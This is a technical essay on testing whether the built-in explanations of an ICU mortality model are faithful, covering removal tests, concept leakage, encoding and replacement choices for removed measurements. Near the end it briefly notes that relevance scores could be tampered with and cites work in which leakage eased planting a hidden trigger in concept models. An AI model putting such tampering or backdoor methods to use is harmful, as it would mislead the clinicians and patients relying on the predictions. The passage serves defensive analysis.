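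Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the same problem for methods that measure the local slope. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives the input a score of zero even though it caused the entire rise. Removing the input completely would reveal its effect in this example. In the patient with six failing organs, however, completely removing one organ's contribution doesn't reveal its effect, because the other five keep the sigmoid near its maximum.

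Very confident predictions are common. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied removal tests on an image classifier that gave over 99% probability to its chosen class for 59% of the test images. In one test, which removed the lowest-scored pixels first, two explanation methods did worse than random removal on the full set of images, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the classifier's confidence was 80% or lower. In intensive care, the more common problem is that most patient-hours already have a low predicted risk of death, so dropping a concept can lower it only slightly.

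Researchers could avoid this by measuring the fall in the score before the sigmoid, but that would make the test more circular. The fall would then be exactly αⱼcⱼ, so its correlation with the contribution would be 1 by arithmetic.

### Dropping several concepts together

Ancona and colleagues propose a broader test called Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the attributions of n features add up to the change in output when all n are removed at once. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains, no attribution method satisfies this exactly for every n, so researchers remove random subsets and calculate the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output. An image has too many subsets to test them all, but the ICU model's six organs form only 63, so a researcher could test every one.

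For the man in shock, dropping the lungs and circulation together lowers the risk by 32.3 points, while the reductions from dropping each one alone add up to 35.8. For the patient with six maximal contributions, dropping two organs together lowers the risk by 10.1 points, while the separate reductions add up to 5.9. Both differences arise because the sigmoid is curved. Before the sigmoid is applied, the contributions add up exactly for all 63 subsets.

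Dropping several concepts together would therefore reveal little more about the ICU model's last layer than dropping them one at a time. Removal tests usually have to assume that the parts are independent, but here the formula makes them so. Joint removal is more informative when the parts can interact. For example, Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with a grey patch and found that the size of the patch strongly affected which parts seemed important.

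The effect of changing a concept is harder to interpret when concepts depend on each other. *TRACE* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts first and then uses only those concepts to assess whether a brain tumour is responding to treatment. The researchers replaced its predicted concept values with correct ones, several at a time. When they corrected the most influential concepts first, performance rose steeply over about the first five and then levelled off. When they corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below that of the uncorrected model once they had changed more than two. Because the concepts are interdependent, correcting only some of them can give the model contradictory inputs, such as a corrected tumour measurement that doesn't match an uncorrected percentage change.

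The ICU model's last layer can't fail in this way because it only adds its inputs. But a sum also can't reflect how unusual healthy kidneys are in a patient whose other organs are all failing. A test that changes the record itself would have to account for such combinations.

### One correlation per patient, or one for everybody

After running the test on many patients, a researcher can calculate a correlation across each patient's six organs and average those correlations, or calculate one correlation across all organs from all patients. The two methods can give very different results.

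Suppose that some hours earlier the man in shock was less ill, with each concept value half as large as in the table, each relevance score a quarter as large, and a predicted risk of 15%. The organs are in the same order, so α is no better a guide to the falls, and the correlation for that hour is again 0.43. But pooling the two hours into a single correlation with 12 points raises it to 0.71.

The rise occurs because the αs and the falls are both larger in the later hour. A high α therefore goes with a large fall, even though α hardly helps to rank the organs by their falls within either hour. The real model could easily produce this pattern, since Kumar and colleagues report that the relevance scores of several organs increase as the predicted risk goes up. A doctor wants to know which of this patient's organs matter most to the prediction, and only the correlation within a patient helps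 to answer that.

A correlation within a patient uses only six points, which is very few, as the effect of the liver in the example shows. Many survivors also have several healthy organs, so most of their falls are close to zero and tiny differences determine the correlation. If all six falls are zero, the correlation is undefined. These uninformative cases could dominate an average over all patients, since most patients survive.

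Tomsett and colleagues examined how reliable the within-case version is, using a network that classifies small colour photographs with 86% accuracy. They tested four explanation methods and a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. For each of 10,000 images, they changed 100 pixels one by one and correlated the pixels' scores with the drops in the network's confidence. The correlations varied widely between images and averaged close to zero for every method. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first.

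They also checked whether the test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Agreement was at most 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The test also correlated only weakly with another removal test, which deletes the highest-scored pixels cumulatively, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.34 across the five methods, including the edge detector.

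The numbers don't apply to the ICU model, because a single pixel barely matters to an image classifier while one of six organs can matter a lot, and zeroing a weight in a sum doesn't require a replacement colour. The wide spread between cases is still a good reason to publish the distribution of correlations and not just the average. For the ICU model, it would help to show deaths and survivors separately and give results for both α and αc.

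### Versions that the scores could fail

A stronger test is to retrain the model without the concept. Tomsett and colleagues describe a method that does this for images, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It corrupts the highest-scored pixels in the training images and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the scores had identified pixels that carried important information.

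The equivalent here would be to train a model with five organs instead of six and compare its accuracy with the original's. Unlike the original model with one weight set to zero, the new model could adapt to the missing concept during training, so its accuracy couldn't be calculated from the original's last layer. Covering every organ would take six retrained models, each trained several times because two training runs of the same design can differ by chance. Small effects would also be hard to detect, since the 95% confidence interval for the full model's AUROC runs from 0.915 to 0.947 in the 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues.

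Retraining, though, measures whether a concept is replaceable for the task, not how much the trained model uses it. If removing the kidney concept hardly affects accuracy, the original model might still have relied on it heavily, while the new one learned to get the same information elsewhere. The new model's relevance network would still receive creatinine, for instance, and could raise the lungs' α whenever creatinine is high. Retraining also can't assess an individual explanation, as Tomsett and colleagues note about ROAR, because it gives one result for a whole set of patients.

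The other option is to keep the trained model and change the patient's measurements, so that both networks respond, as in the earlier example of the woman whose kidneys recovered. If the kidneys of the man in shock also recover, his kidney value drops from 0.5 to 0, and the display implies that his risk should fall by 8.7 points. But if the relevance network also lowers α for the lungs from 0.9 to 0.7 and for the circulation from 0.8 to 0.7, the score drops to −0.50 and his risk falls by 14.7 points to 38%. The display then leaves out about 40% of the effect, which the concept-dropping test would not have revealed.

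Repeating this over many patients gives a predicted and an actual fall for each change, and the two can disagree. A researcher would need to alter related measurements together so that the new record still resembles a real patient's. It would also help to make a second set of predictions using the average α for each organ instead of each patient's own αs. Concept values alone did very well in the six-organ example, so a high correlation wouldn't by itself support the relevance scores. The test would support them only if the patients' own αs gave clearly better predictions than the averages.

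## Can the scores carry information that the concept names do not cover?

The model computes both c and α from the whole hospital record, including the patient's age, diagnosis and heart rate. Information about death that has nothing to do with the kidneys can therefore enter the kidney contribution through either number. A doctor who sees that the kidneys contributed 0.35 to a patient's score will assume that the 0.35 reflects the state of the kidneys, but the model's arithmetic can't guarantee this. Researchers call it leakage when the unrelated information enters through c. When it enters through α, the closest term is encoding, which researchers use for other explanation methods.

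### Extra information in a concept value

SOFA gives whole points, so on the rescaled range a recorded kidney value can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The ICU model's forecast can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose two patients will both reach 3 kidney points, and the model forecasts 0.74 for one and 0.79 for the other. Both forecasts are close to the correct value of 0.75. But if the model tends to give slightly higher values to older patients, the score labeled "kidneys" also gives the last layer some information about age.

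A model with hard concepts rounds each one to a permitted category before using it, while a model with soft concepts passes on probabilities or other graded values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one concept is present. Hard concepts that a model learns separately from the answer can't leak, meaning they can't carry information about the answer that their names don't cover. When the researchers trained soft concepts together with the answer and gave the concepts little weight, the values labelled "concept 1" looked more like the answer than like concept 1.

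They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which a local biopsy doesn't show, so the model can learn to encode that information in the value for tumour grade. SOFA has similar gaps, since it leaves out age and chronic illness.

The ICU model has soft concepts and trains them jointly with the mortality prediction, which are the conditions for leakage. The published training loss gives a rough idea of how strong the pressure is. Write c*ⱼ for the recorded SOFA value of organ j, p for the predicted risk, and y for the outcome (1 if the patient dies within the day, 0 otherwise). For a single hour, the mortality term changes with cⱼ at the rate (p − y)αⱼ, and the organ term at the rate 20(cⱼ − c*ⱼ). If training could set each value freely, it would stop where the two cancel:

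cⱼ − c*ⱼ = (y − p)αⱼ / 20

The right-hand side is at most 0.05, or a fifth of a SOFA point. Six such shifts in the same direction could add 0.3 to the score and multiply the odds of death by 1.35. The limit is six times as large if the code averages the squared error over the organs instead of summing it. In practice, training can't adjust each value independently because the two networks share earlier layers.

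Once the predicted risk p is right, y − p averages zero over similar patients, and the mortality loss stops pushing the organ forecasts c away from the SOFA scores. If the relevance network can make the risk right by itself, c may stay fairly close to the SOFA scores while the relevance scores α carry the extra information.

### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about an outcome before one knows anything else. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.43 bits for death in a group where 8.9% die. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty on average. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the outcome in the model's concept value, compared with the true one:

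CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ; y) − I(c*ᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For example, if recorded kidney scores reduce the uncertainty about death by 0.04 bits and the model's kidney values reduce it by 0.06, the difference is 0.02 bits and CTL is 0.02/0.43, or about 0.05. A negative difference indicates a poor forecast rather than leakage, so it counts as zero.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that one concept value holds about another:

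ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) − I(c*ᵢ; c*ⱼ)/√(H(c*ᵢ)H(c*ⱼ)))

Organs often fail together, so kidney and lung values should share some information. ICL measures only what they share beyond what the true scores share. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and researchers can average them over all concepts. Under the rule Parisini and colleagues propose, one model leaks more than another if both its measures are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other about the same. If one is higher and the other lower, the rule does not rank the models.

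The researchers checked the measures against concept correction, which replaces the model's concept values with the true ones and then measures its accuracy. If the last layer relied on the concepts as named, true values shouldn't lower accuracy. In one comparison, two image models each had an accuracy of 1.000 on both the concepts and the final task. After every concept was corrected, one model matched the accuracy of a last layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it.

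The agreement between the ICU model's organ forecasts and the SOFA scores is therefore compatible with a great deal of leakage.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and the accuracy lost in correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. Both correlations were lowest on the only medical dataset, which contains images of skin lesions.

Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after concept correction as proof of leakage, but they don't take good results as proof that there is none. Correcting all the concepts at once is safer than correcting a few, which can create contradictory inputs, as in the brain tumour model.

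### SOFA concepts in two hospital studies

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for leakage in a task similar to the ICU model's. They used 18 concepts, three severity levels for each of the six SOFA scores, to predict whether intensive care patients would recover or die. The dataset is named as MIMIC-IV in the text but MIMIC-III in the table labels. They define leakage as I(y; c | c*), the information that soft concept values add about the outcome once the hard values are known.

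Their method starts with a decision tree built on the true, hard concepts. The tree sorts patients into groups until the concepts can't usefully divide them any further. The researchers then try to split each group with a second tree that uses the model's soft values for the same concepts, without allowing smaller groups than before. If this succeeds, the soft values must contain information that the hard ones don't.

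Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in a group die, so the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Splitting the group by the decimals of the kidney value gives 40 patients with 16 deaths and 60 with 4 deaths. The average uncertainty falls to 0.60 bits, so the split shows about 0.12 bits of leakage.

The table shows accuracy on the mortality task for two kinds of last stage, a decision tree and a network that produces logical rules.

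| Concepts | Decision tree | Logic network |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 81.65% | 82.65% |
| Soft, trained before the last stage | 83.05% | 83.34% |
| Soft, trained jointly with it | – | 82.85–83.74% |

In mortality prediction, soft concepts gained at most 1.4 points over hard ones. Leakage can help far more on other tasks. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo classified handwritten digits from six measurements of shape, the logic network's accuracy rose from 46% with hard concepts to 98% with jointly trained soft ones. The mortality result is mildly reassuring about c, but their network identified the SOFA categories with 98.67% accuracy, so there was little uncertainty for the soft values to convey. The ICU model forecasts the next 24 hours, so its graded values have more room to carry other information.

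In a third result, an ordinary network without concepts reached 92.74% on the same mortality task, about nine points above the best concept model. The SOFA concepts evidently missed much of the information in the record that helps predict death. Yet Kumar and colleagues report that their ICU model, which has only six SOFA concepts, performs about as well as a baseline without any. The cohorts, prediction windows and measures of accuracy differ, and the reported results of the ICU model are inconsistent, so this comparison proves nothing by itself. But if the ICU model really is as accurate as its baseline, information from outside the SOFA scores probably enters through c or α.

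Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, calculated CTL and ICL for clinical concepts used to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, rather than to predict mortality. They used the records of 1,953 MIMIC-IV patients, 1,030 of whom had ARDS according to an expert clinician. The plain model used 12 concepts based on SOFA scores and two describing earlier lung disease. A second model added eight concepts, such as pneumonia and heart failure, that a language model extracted from clinical notes.

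Narain and colleagues conclude that the added concepts reduced leakage, but their figures are less clear. Averaged over the 14 original concepts, ICL fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while CTL rose from 0.012 to 0.020. They consider the CTL values similar, in which case the rule from Parisini and colleagues favours the model with notes. If the rise is real, the rule doesn't favour either model. The published values have no confidence intervals, so it's hard to tell whether the rise is real. All the averages are small on a scale that goes up to 1.

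They also cite a mutual information score that almost tripled, but this score compares the true diagnosis with the predicted one, so it measures how well the model predicts. A leaky model could also score well on it. Part of the improvement may be circular, because the clinician who assigned the diagnoses read free-text notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and the language model extracted its concepts, including an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, from the same kinds of document.

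Their correction experiment shows how easily this test can mislead. The plain model missed 77 ARDS cases and raised 46 false alarms. Replacing three concept values with the true ones fixed 24 of the missed cases and 40 of the false alarms. Replacing them with averages from the training data fixed 26 and 40. Because the researchers tested only patients the model had misclassified, any change that flipped the diagnosis counted as a correction. If the true values fixed more errors than the averages did, that would be better evidence that they matter.

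### How the relevance network can encode risk

CTL, ICL and the tree method examine only the concept values. That is appropriate for a concept bottleneck model, where the predicted outcome depends on the concepts alone. The ICU model isn't strictly a concept bottleneck model, because its relevance network takes the record directly as input.

As before, the response of the score s to one input x, such as the patient's age, has a part through c and a part through α:

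∂s/∂x = Σ αᵢ ∂cᵢ/∂x + Σ cᵢ ∂αᵢ/∂x

The displayed scores leave out the second part. A gradient penalty is meant to suppress that part, but the ICU model's published loss does not include one.

The effect can be large. The man in shock from the previous section has a risk of 52%, and his six concept values add up to 2.80. Suppose he were ten years older with the same organ forecasts, and the age difference raised every α by 0.05. His score would rise by 0.14 and his risk to 56%. The display would show each of the six organs mattering slightly more, but not that age caused the change. The relevance network could move his risk anywhere from 12% (every α at 0) to 69% (every α at 1) without any change in his organ forecasts. It has much less influence on the risk of a patient with healthy organs.

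*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case of the same problem in explanation methods that select a few inputs. One network selects the pixels that supposedly matter in a picture of a digit, and a second network, trained alongside it, classifies the digit from those pixels. With just one selected pixel, the pair classified 96% of digits correctly. A single pixel doesn't contain enough information for that, but the first network had already classified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, for example by selecting one position for a 3 and another for a 7. When the researchers evaluated the selected pixels with a model that hadn't learned this code, accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

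Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the weights of a linear model for each case can encode the answer in those weights. The relevance network does almost exactly this. Its last layer already turns higher αs into a higher risk, so no second network has to learn a code.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) formally defines an explanation as encoding if the choice of what to show carries information about the outcome beyond the values shown. For example, an explanation could show a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether pneumonia is likely from which one is shown.

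For the ICU model, a natural equivalent is to ask whether α says anything about death beyond c. Mutual information then separates the two routes exactly:

I(y; c, α | c*) = I(y; c | c*) + I(y; α | c, c*)

The left side is all the information about death that the displayed numbers contain beyond the recorded SOFA scores. The first term on the right is leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it, and the second is the information that the relevance scores add. A model with no leakage could still have a large second term.

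Removal tests may not detect encoding. Puli and colleagues constructed data in which one input acts as a switch that decides which of two other inputs determines the outcome. An explanation that always shows the deciding input but never the switch is encoding, because which input it shows reveals the switch's position. This explanation still gets the best possible score on ROAR, the retraining test described earlier, because the remaining inputs cannot predict the outcome once the deciding one is removed.

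EVAL-X, the evaluation method from Jethani and colleagues, measures how well the shown values alone predict the outcome. Its highest possible score always goes to an explanation that doesn't encode, but among short explanations, one that encodes can still score higher than one that doesn't. On pictures of cats and dogs, it gave −0.41 to an encoding explanation and −0.61 to an uninformative one that didn't encode, where higher is better. Puli and colleagues' measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for information carried by the choice of which values to show. This lowered the encoding explanation's score to −0.87 and left the other at −0.61. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-word explanations of film reviews, built to encode the predicted label, scored 83.7% on EVAL-X's accuracy measure, high enough to escape detection.

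α can carry information for good reasons. Kidney failure may be more dangerous at 85 than at 40, so a model that raises the kidney α with age could be medically sensible. Jethani and colleagues give a similar example for patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about the risk of death, so an explanation that shows only the scan omits the reason for choosing it. In such cases, the explanation is incomplete even though the relevance score is informative.

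If all six αs simply rise and fall with the overall risk, the problem is more troubling, because they would then repeat the prediction and give little information about which organ led to it. The chart of the patient who died at 80 hours fits this pattern, but one patient isn't enough to establish it.

### Different scores for the same prediction

The man in shock has a concept value of 1.0 for the circulation and 0.5 for the kidneys. Their relevance scores are 0.80 and 0.70. Lowering the score for the circulation by 0.1 takes 0.1 from the total, and raising the score for the kidneys by 0.2 puts it back:

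(0.80 − 0.10) × 1.0 + (0.70 + 0.20) × 0.5 = 1.15 = 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 0.5

His risk is still 52%, but the kidneys now have a higher relevance score than the circulation. The scores can vary far more when all six organs are included. Given his organ forecasts and his risk, the αs for the kidneys, liver, clotting and nervous system could each be anything from 0 to 1. Only the circulation's α is constrained much, to at least 0.30. A score of 0.75 for every organ would also give the same risk.

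The same exchange works for every patient at once. For a small number t, we can lower the circulation's α by t times the kidney value and raise the kidneys' α by t times the circulation value. The two changes cancel, and t = 0.2 gives the numbers above. As long as every α stays between 0 and 1, a network that computed these altered scores would make the same predictions for all patients. It would also have the same training loss, because α affects the published loss only through the predicted risk. Which version training produces depends on things like the random starting weights and a mild bias toward small weights.

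Each network would accurately display the numbers it multiplies, but Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption, that models with the same predictions should get the same explanations, would not hold for the pair. A doctor couldn't treat "the kidneys matter more than the circulation" as a fact about the patient, or even as a conclusion the data support, because an equally good model would rank them in the opposite order.

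*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models and found that trees, linear models and neural networks with equivalent predictions often had different feature attributions. Attributions agreed perfectly between models of the same class trained on the same data. That agreement may not extend to self-explaining networks, because the exchange above needs no change of architecture.

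The gradient penalty keeps explanations stable and also removes much of the arbitrariness in the αs. If the penalty were exactly zero, the αs would have to satisfy ∇s = Σ αᵢ∇cᵢ. Only one set of αs can do that, provided that no organ's gradient ∇cᵢ is a linear combination of the other five.

This freedom could also allow tampering. Someone could look for a slight change to the record that shifts the relevance scores along one of these directions without changing the organ forecasts or the risk. A hospital that monitored only the predictions wouldn't notice. Whether a small enough change exists depends on the trained network, and Kumar and colleagues don't report searching for one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found unstable explanations for handwritten digits, which gives some reason for concern. Parisini and colleagues also cite work on attacks against concept-based models, including a study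 in which leakage made it easier to plant a hidden trigger that changes the prediction.

### When a built-in explanation needs no further check

The usual argument for built-in explanations is that there is no separate explainer to get things wrong. This largely holds for a model that rounds its concepts to SOFA points, learns them separately from the outcome and gives each a fixed weight, because everything that affects the prediction is then visible. One would still have to check that the concept values match the SOFA scores, but age and heart rate could not affect the predicted risk except through those values.

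The ICU model has none of these features. Its built-in explanations therefore need no faithfulness check as descriptions of the last-layer arithmetic, but they do need one if doctors take the display to mean that the risk is high because of the named organs.

Even when a model is designed to produce readable rules, those rules may not match its predictions. In the mortality study by Ragkousis and Parbhoo, the rules extracted from the logic network matched that network's predictions only 56% of the time. The decision tree's rules matched its predictions every time because the tree uses those rules to make them.

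### Tests that could separate the two routes

Anyone with the trained ICU model could use the tests proposed below to measure how much information enters through c and how much through α. Kumar and colleagues report none of these tests, although other researchers have used one of them, concept correction, on other models.

| Change | What it takes away | What a fall in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
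| Give every patient the average α for each organ | All differences in α between patients | Patient-specific αs help predict death |
| Give all six organs the patient's own average α | Differences in α between organs | The ranking of organs matters, not just the overall level |
| Swap αs between patients with nearly equal organ forecasts | What α knows beyond those forecasts | α encodes information from the rest of the record |
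| Round organ forecasts to whole SOFA points | The decimals | Soft values carry extra information |
| Replace organ forecasts with recorded SOFA scores | Everything in c beyond the recorded scores | c leaks |

Giving all organs the same α may reveal the most about the display. The man in shock has an average α of 0.71, and using it for every organ would lower his predicted risk only from 52% to 50%. If the same were true across the test set, the differences between organs that doctors see on the chart would contribute almost nothing to the predictions.

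Swapping αs between patients with the same organ forecasts comes closest to measuring I(y; α | c). Suppose another patient has the same six organ forecasts as the man but αs half as large. With those αs, the man's risk would be 28% instead of 52%, and the whole difference would come from the relevance network. Swapping at random among all patients would be easier, but it would pair some αs with organ forecasts they never occur with, so a fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret.

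Rounding can also remove legitimate uncertainty along with any leaked information. A forecast of 0.62, for example, may reflect doubt about whether the kidney score will reach 2 points or 3.

Concept correction needs particular care in this model because the recorded SOFA scores come from the next 24 hours. Inserting them gives the model information about the future, which could raise accuracy enough to hide the harm from removing leaked information. A fairer comparison would be with a relevance network and last layer retrained on the recorded scores, since these would have the same information about the future.

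A researcher could also rebuild the model to block these routes. Rounding the concept values and training them separately would stop leakage, and giving the relevance network only those six values would stop it from using age or heart rate. The relevance scores still wouldn't be unique, because the exchange between circulation and kidneys requires only the concept values. Fixed weights would solve that if the organs vary independently enough in the data, but then the model couldn't give kidney failure more weight in one patient than in another. The rebuilt model would probably be less accurate, and the difference in accuracy would indicate how much the original relied on information outside the SOFA scores.

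## How can part of a patient's record be removed without misleading the test?

Post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients score raw measurements rather than concepts, so researchers compare them by removing the top-scored measurements from a patient's record and seeing how far the prediction changes. But the model has to receive something in place of each removed measurement, and the replacement may also affect the prediction.

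### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Let f(x) be the predicted risk for a record x, and let Tₖ be the k measurements that an explanation scores highest. Then

comprehensiveness(k) = f(x) − f(x without Tₖ)

sufficiency(k) = f(x) − f(Tₖ alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a sufficiency close to zero, because the top measurements should reproduce the prediction by themselves. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average comprehensiveness as k increases:

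AOPC = [comprehensiveness(1) + … + comprehensiveness(K)] / K

Suppose a simple model uses four measurements to estimate the risk of death for the invented 70-year-old woman with kidney failure. If all four were typical, her score before the sigmoid would be −2.5. Her creatinine of 4.1 adds 1.5, her poor oxygen ratio adds 0.8 and her slightly reduced consciousness adds 0.3. Her lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is low and subtracts 0.6. The total is −0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a risk of 37.8%. For now, removing a measurement means replacing it with a typical value.

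| Top-scored measurements | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness (points) | Risk with them alone | Sufficiency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 11.9% | 25.8 | 26.9% | 10.9 |
| Creatinine, oxygen | 5.7% | 32.0 | 45.0% | −7.3 |
| Creatinine, oxygen, lactate | 10.0% | 27.8 | 31.0% | 6.8 |

Her AOPC over the three steps is 28.5 points. Sufficiency is negative in the second row because the model receives two alarming measurements without the reassuring lactate and so overestimates her risk.

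*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so a negative sufficiency raises the score. The second row gets 0.34, more than its comprehensiveness of 0.32, even though the model predicts the wrong risk from the two measurements alone. Using the absolute value of sufficiency would avoid this.

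### Effects that cancel out

Lactate affects this model twice as much as consciousness does. Yet an explanation that wrongly ranked consciousness third and lactate last would have a higher AOPC, 30.4 instead of 28.5, because removing lactate raises the predicted risk again and cancels part of the earlier fall.

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) show on real data that the order in which points are removed affects the test result. They explained a mortality model with Integrated Gradients, whose scores can be positive or negative, and then masked 10% of the data points. When they masked the points with the largest scores regardless of sign, the model kept its original prediction 97.4% of the time. When they used the same explanation method but started with the points that most supported the prediction, the model kept it only 85.5% of the time.

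They propose removing points one at a time and adding up the size of every change, whichever direction it goes. They call this the cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the record after k removals and F lists the probabilities of all outcomes. Counting only the probability of death, the correct ranking of the woman's measurements gets about 36 points and the one that puts consciousness third gets about 33. (The published formula doubles both numbers because it also counts the probability of survival.)

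Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative points can inflate CPD. Wrongly putting the woman's lactate ahead of her oxygen ratio, for example, would raise her CPD to about 44. *TimeSliver* (2026) instead tests negative scores separately, by masking the time points that count most against the predicted class and checking whether the model's score for that class rises.

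### Five ways to remove one creatinine result

Suppose the woman's previous creatinine, twelve hours earlier, was 3.9, and the median for all patients is 1.1. Her other kidney results suggest a value of 2.7, 3.5 or 4.3, all equally likely. The model also lowers its score by 0.7 if there is no creatinine test, because staff order fewer tests for patients who are doing well.

| Removal | What the model receives | New risk | Fall (points) |
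|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | No result | 6.3% | 31.5 |
| Set it to zero | 0 | 7.2% | 30.5 |
| Use the population median | 1.1 | 11.9% | 25.8 |
| Sample from what the other results imply | 2.7, 3.5 or 4.3 | 31.4% on average | 6.3 |
| Carry over her nearest value | 3.9 | 35.4% | 2.3 |

The choice of replacement value can reverse whether the test supports an explanation. Replacing her oxygen ratio with the median lowers the risk by 16.3 points, so creatinine matters more by that test. But if her oxygen ratio was much better a few hours ago, and the model would add only 0.3 for that earlier value, carrying it over lowers the risk by 10.9 points, almost five times the fall from carrying over creatinine. Both results are correct, because the median compares her with a typical patient and the earlier value compares her with herself a few hours before.

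Setting a value to zero is hard to justify in raw units, since no living patient has a creatinine of zero. In standardized data, zero usually means the average. When Jang and colleagues masked 10% of the data in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston collection, the CPD of Integrated Gradients was 0.549 when they replaced the masked values with zeros and 0.243 when they used averages. Scores from papers that use different replacements are therefore not comparable.

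Sarpong and Commey treat the main alternatives as different definitions of an absent feature. A marginal definition draws the feature's value from the whole population, while a conditional definition averages the prediction over patients with the same values for the remaining features, E[f(X) | present features]. The two agree only if the features are independent, which creatinine and urine output are not.

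In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to compare deleting measurements with replacing them with either the training-set median or the patient's nearest value. They prefer the nearest value as the most realistic. On one of their five models, the explanation method with the highest AOPC under deletion (0.252) was a distant third when the nearest value was used (0.034). Anyone claiming that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify how the measurements were removed.

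### When a missing test is information

Deletion removes both a result and the fact that somebody ordered the test. In the woman's case, 25.8 of the 31.5 points come from the creatinine value and the other 5.7 from the missing test. If her creatinine had been a normal 1.1, replacing it with the median would have changed nothing, but deleting it would still have lowered her predicted risk from 11.9% to 6.3%. So an explanation that gives a normal result a high score can be faithful, because the model may be using the staff's decision to order the test.

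What deletion does also depends on the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, built an intensive care model that receives every value together with a marker showing whether staff measured it. It fills gaps with a mixture of the last value and the average:

filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

The weight γ tends to shrink over time. If γ is 0.8 and the average creatinine is 1.5, deleting the woman's latest test replaces the result with a filled-in value of about 3.4 and changes the marker from 1 to 0. A researcher could change the value and the marker separately to see which one the model uses.

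The ICU mortality model by Kumar and colleagues has no such marker, and BRITS would fill the gap using neighbouring results, so deleting a result would have much the same effect as carrying over a nearby value. Deletion would therefore test different things in the two models.

Explanation methods have to make a similar choice. Yeo and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients with a zero reference mainly credits the existence of a measurement, while a median reference credits its difference from a typical value. A deletion test would therefore penalize a median-reference explanation for leaving out the effect of a measurement's existence, which it was never meant to capture. Yeo and colleagues also score only measurements that exist, because removing an empty cell does nothing. This restriction makes sense for a removal test, but it means the test can't detect a model that lowers its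 risk estimate because nobody has ordered a lactate test all day. Testing for that would require adding a plausible result to the record.

### Neighbouring hours and related variables

Suppose the woman had two creatinine tests an hour apart, 4.1 and 4.0, and the model used the higher one. Replacing only the 4.1 with the median would lower her predicted risk by about one point, since the model would then use the 4.0. Replacing only the 4.0 would change nothing. Replacing both would lower the predicted risk by 25.8 points. If the model uses both urea and creatinine, urea can hide the effect of replacing creatinine in the same way.

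Sampling from the rest of the record makes this problem worse. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) analyses a model that uses only the current value, f = βX₂, where X₂ = δX₁ + noise and X₁ is the previous value. Knowing X₁ alone shifts the expected prediction by

βδ(X₁ − average of X₁)

With β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and an earlier creatinine 3 mg/dl above average, the shift is 1.35, although the model does not use the earlier value. The paper extends the argument to the overall rankings of time steps produced by SHAP, LIME and some methods designed for time series.

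Removing X₂ and sampling a replacement given X₁ barely changes the prediction, so X₂ looks unimportant even though the model uses it. When only X₁ is kept, sampling restores most of X₂, so X₁ looks nearly sufficient even though the model ignores it. Using the median as the replacement avoids both errors but makes the records less realistic.

Removing related measurements as a group is often better than removing them one at a time. To test whether the ICU mortality model depends on kidney failure, a researcher could change creatinine, urea and urine output together over the whole day. For a fair comparison, every explanation would have to use the same groups, because removing more measurements usually has a larger effect.

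### Records unlike any real patient's

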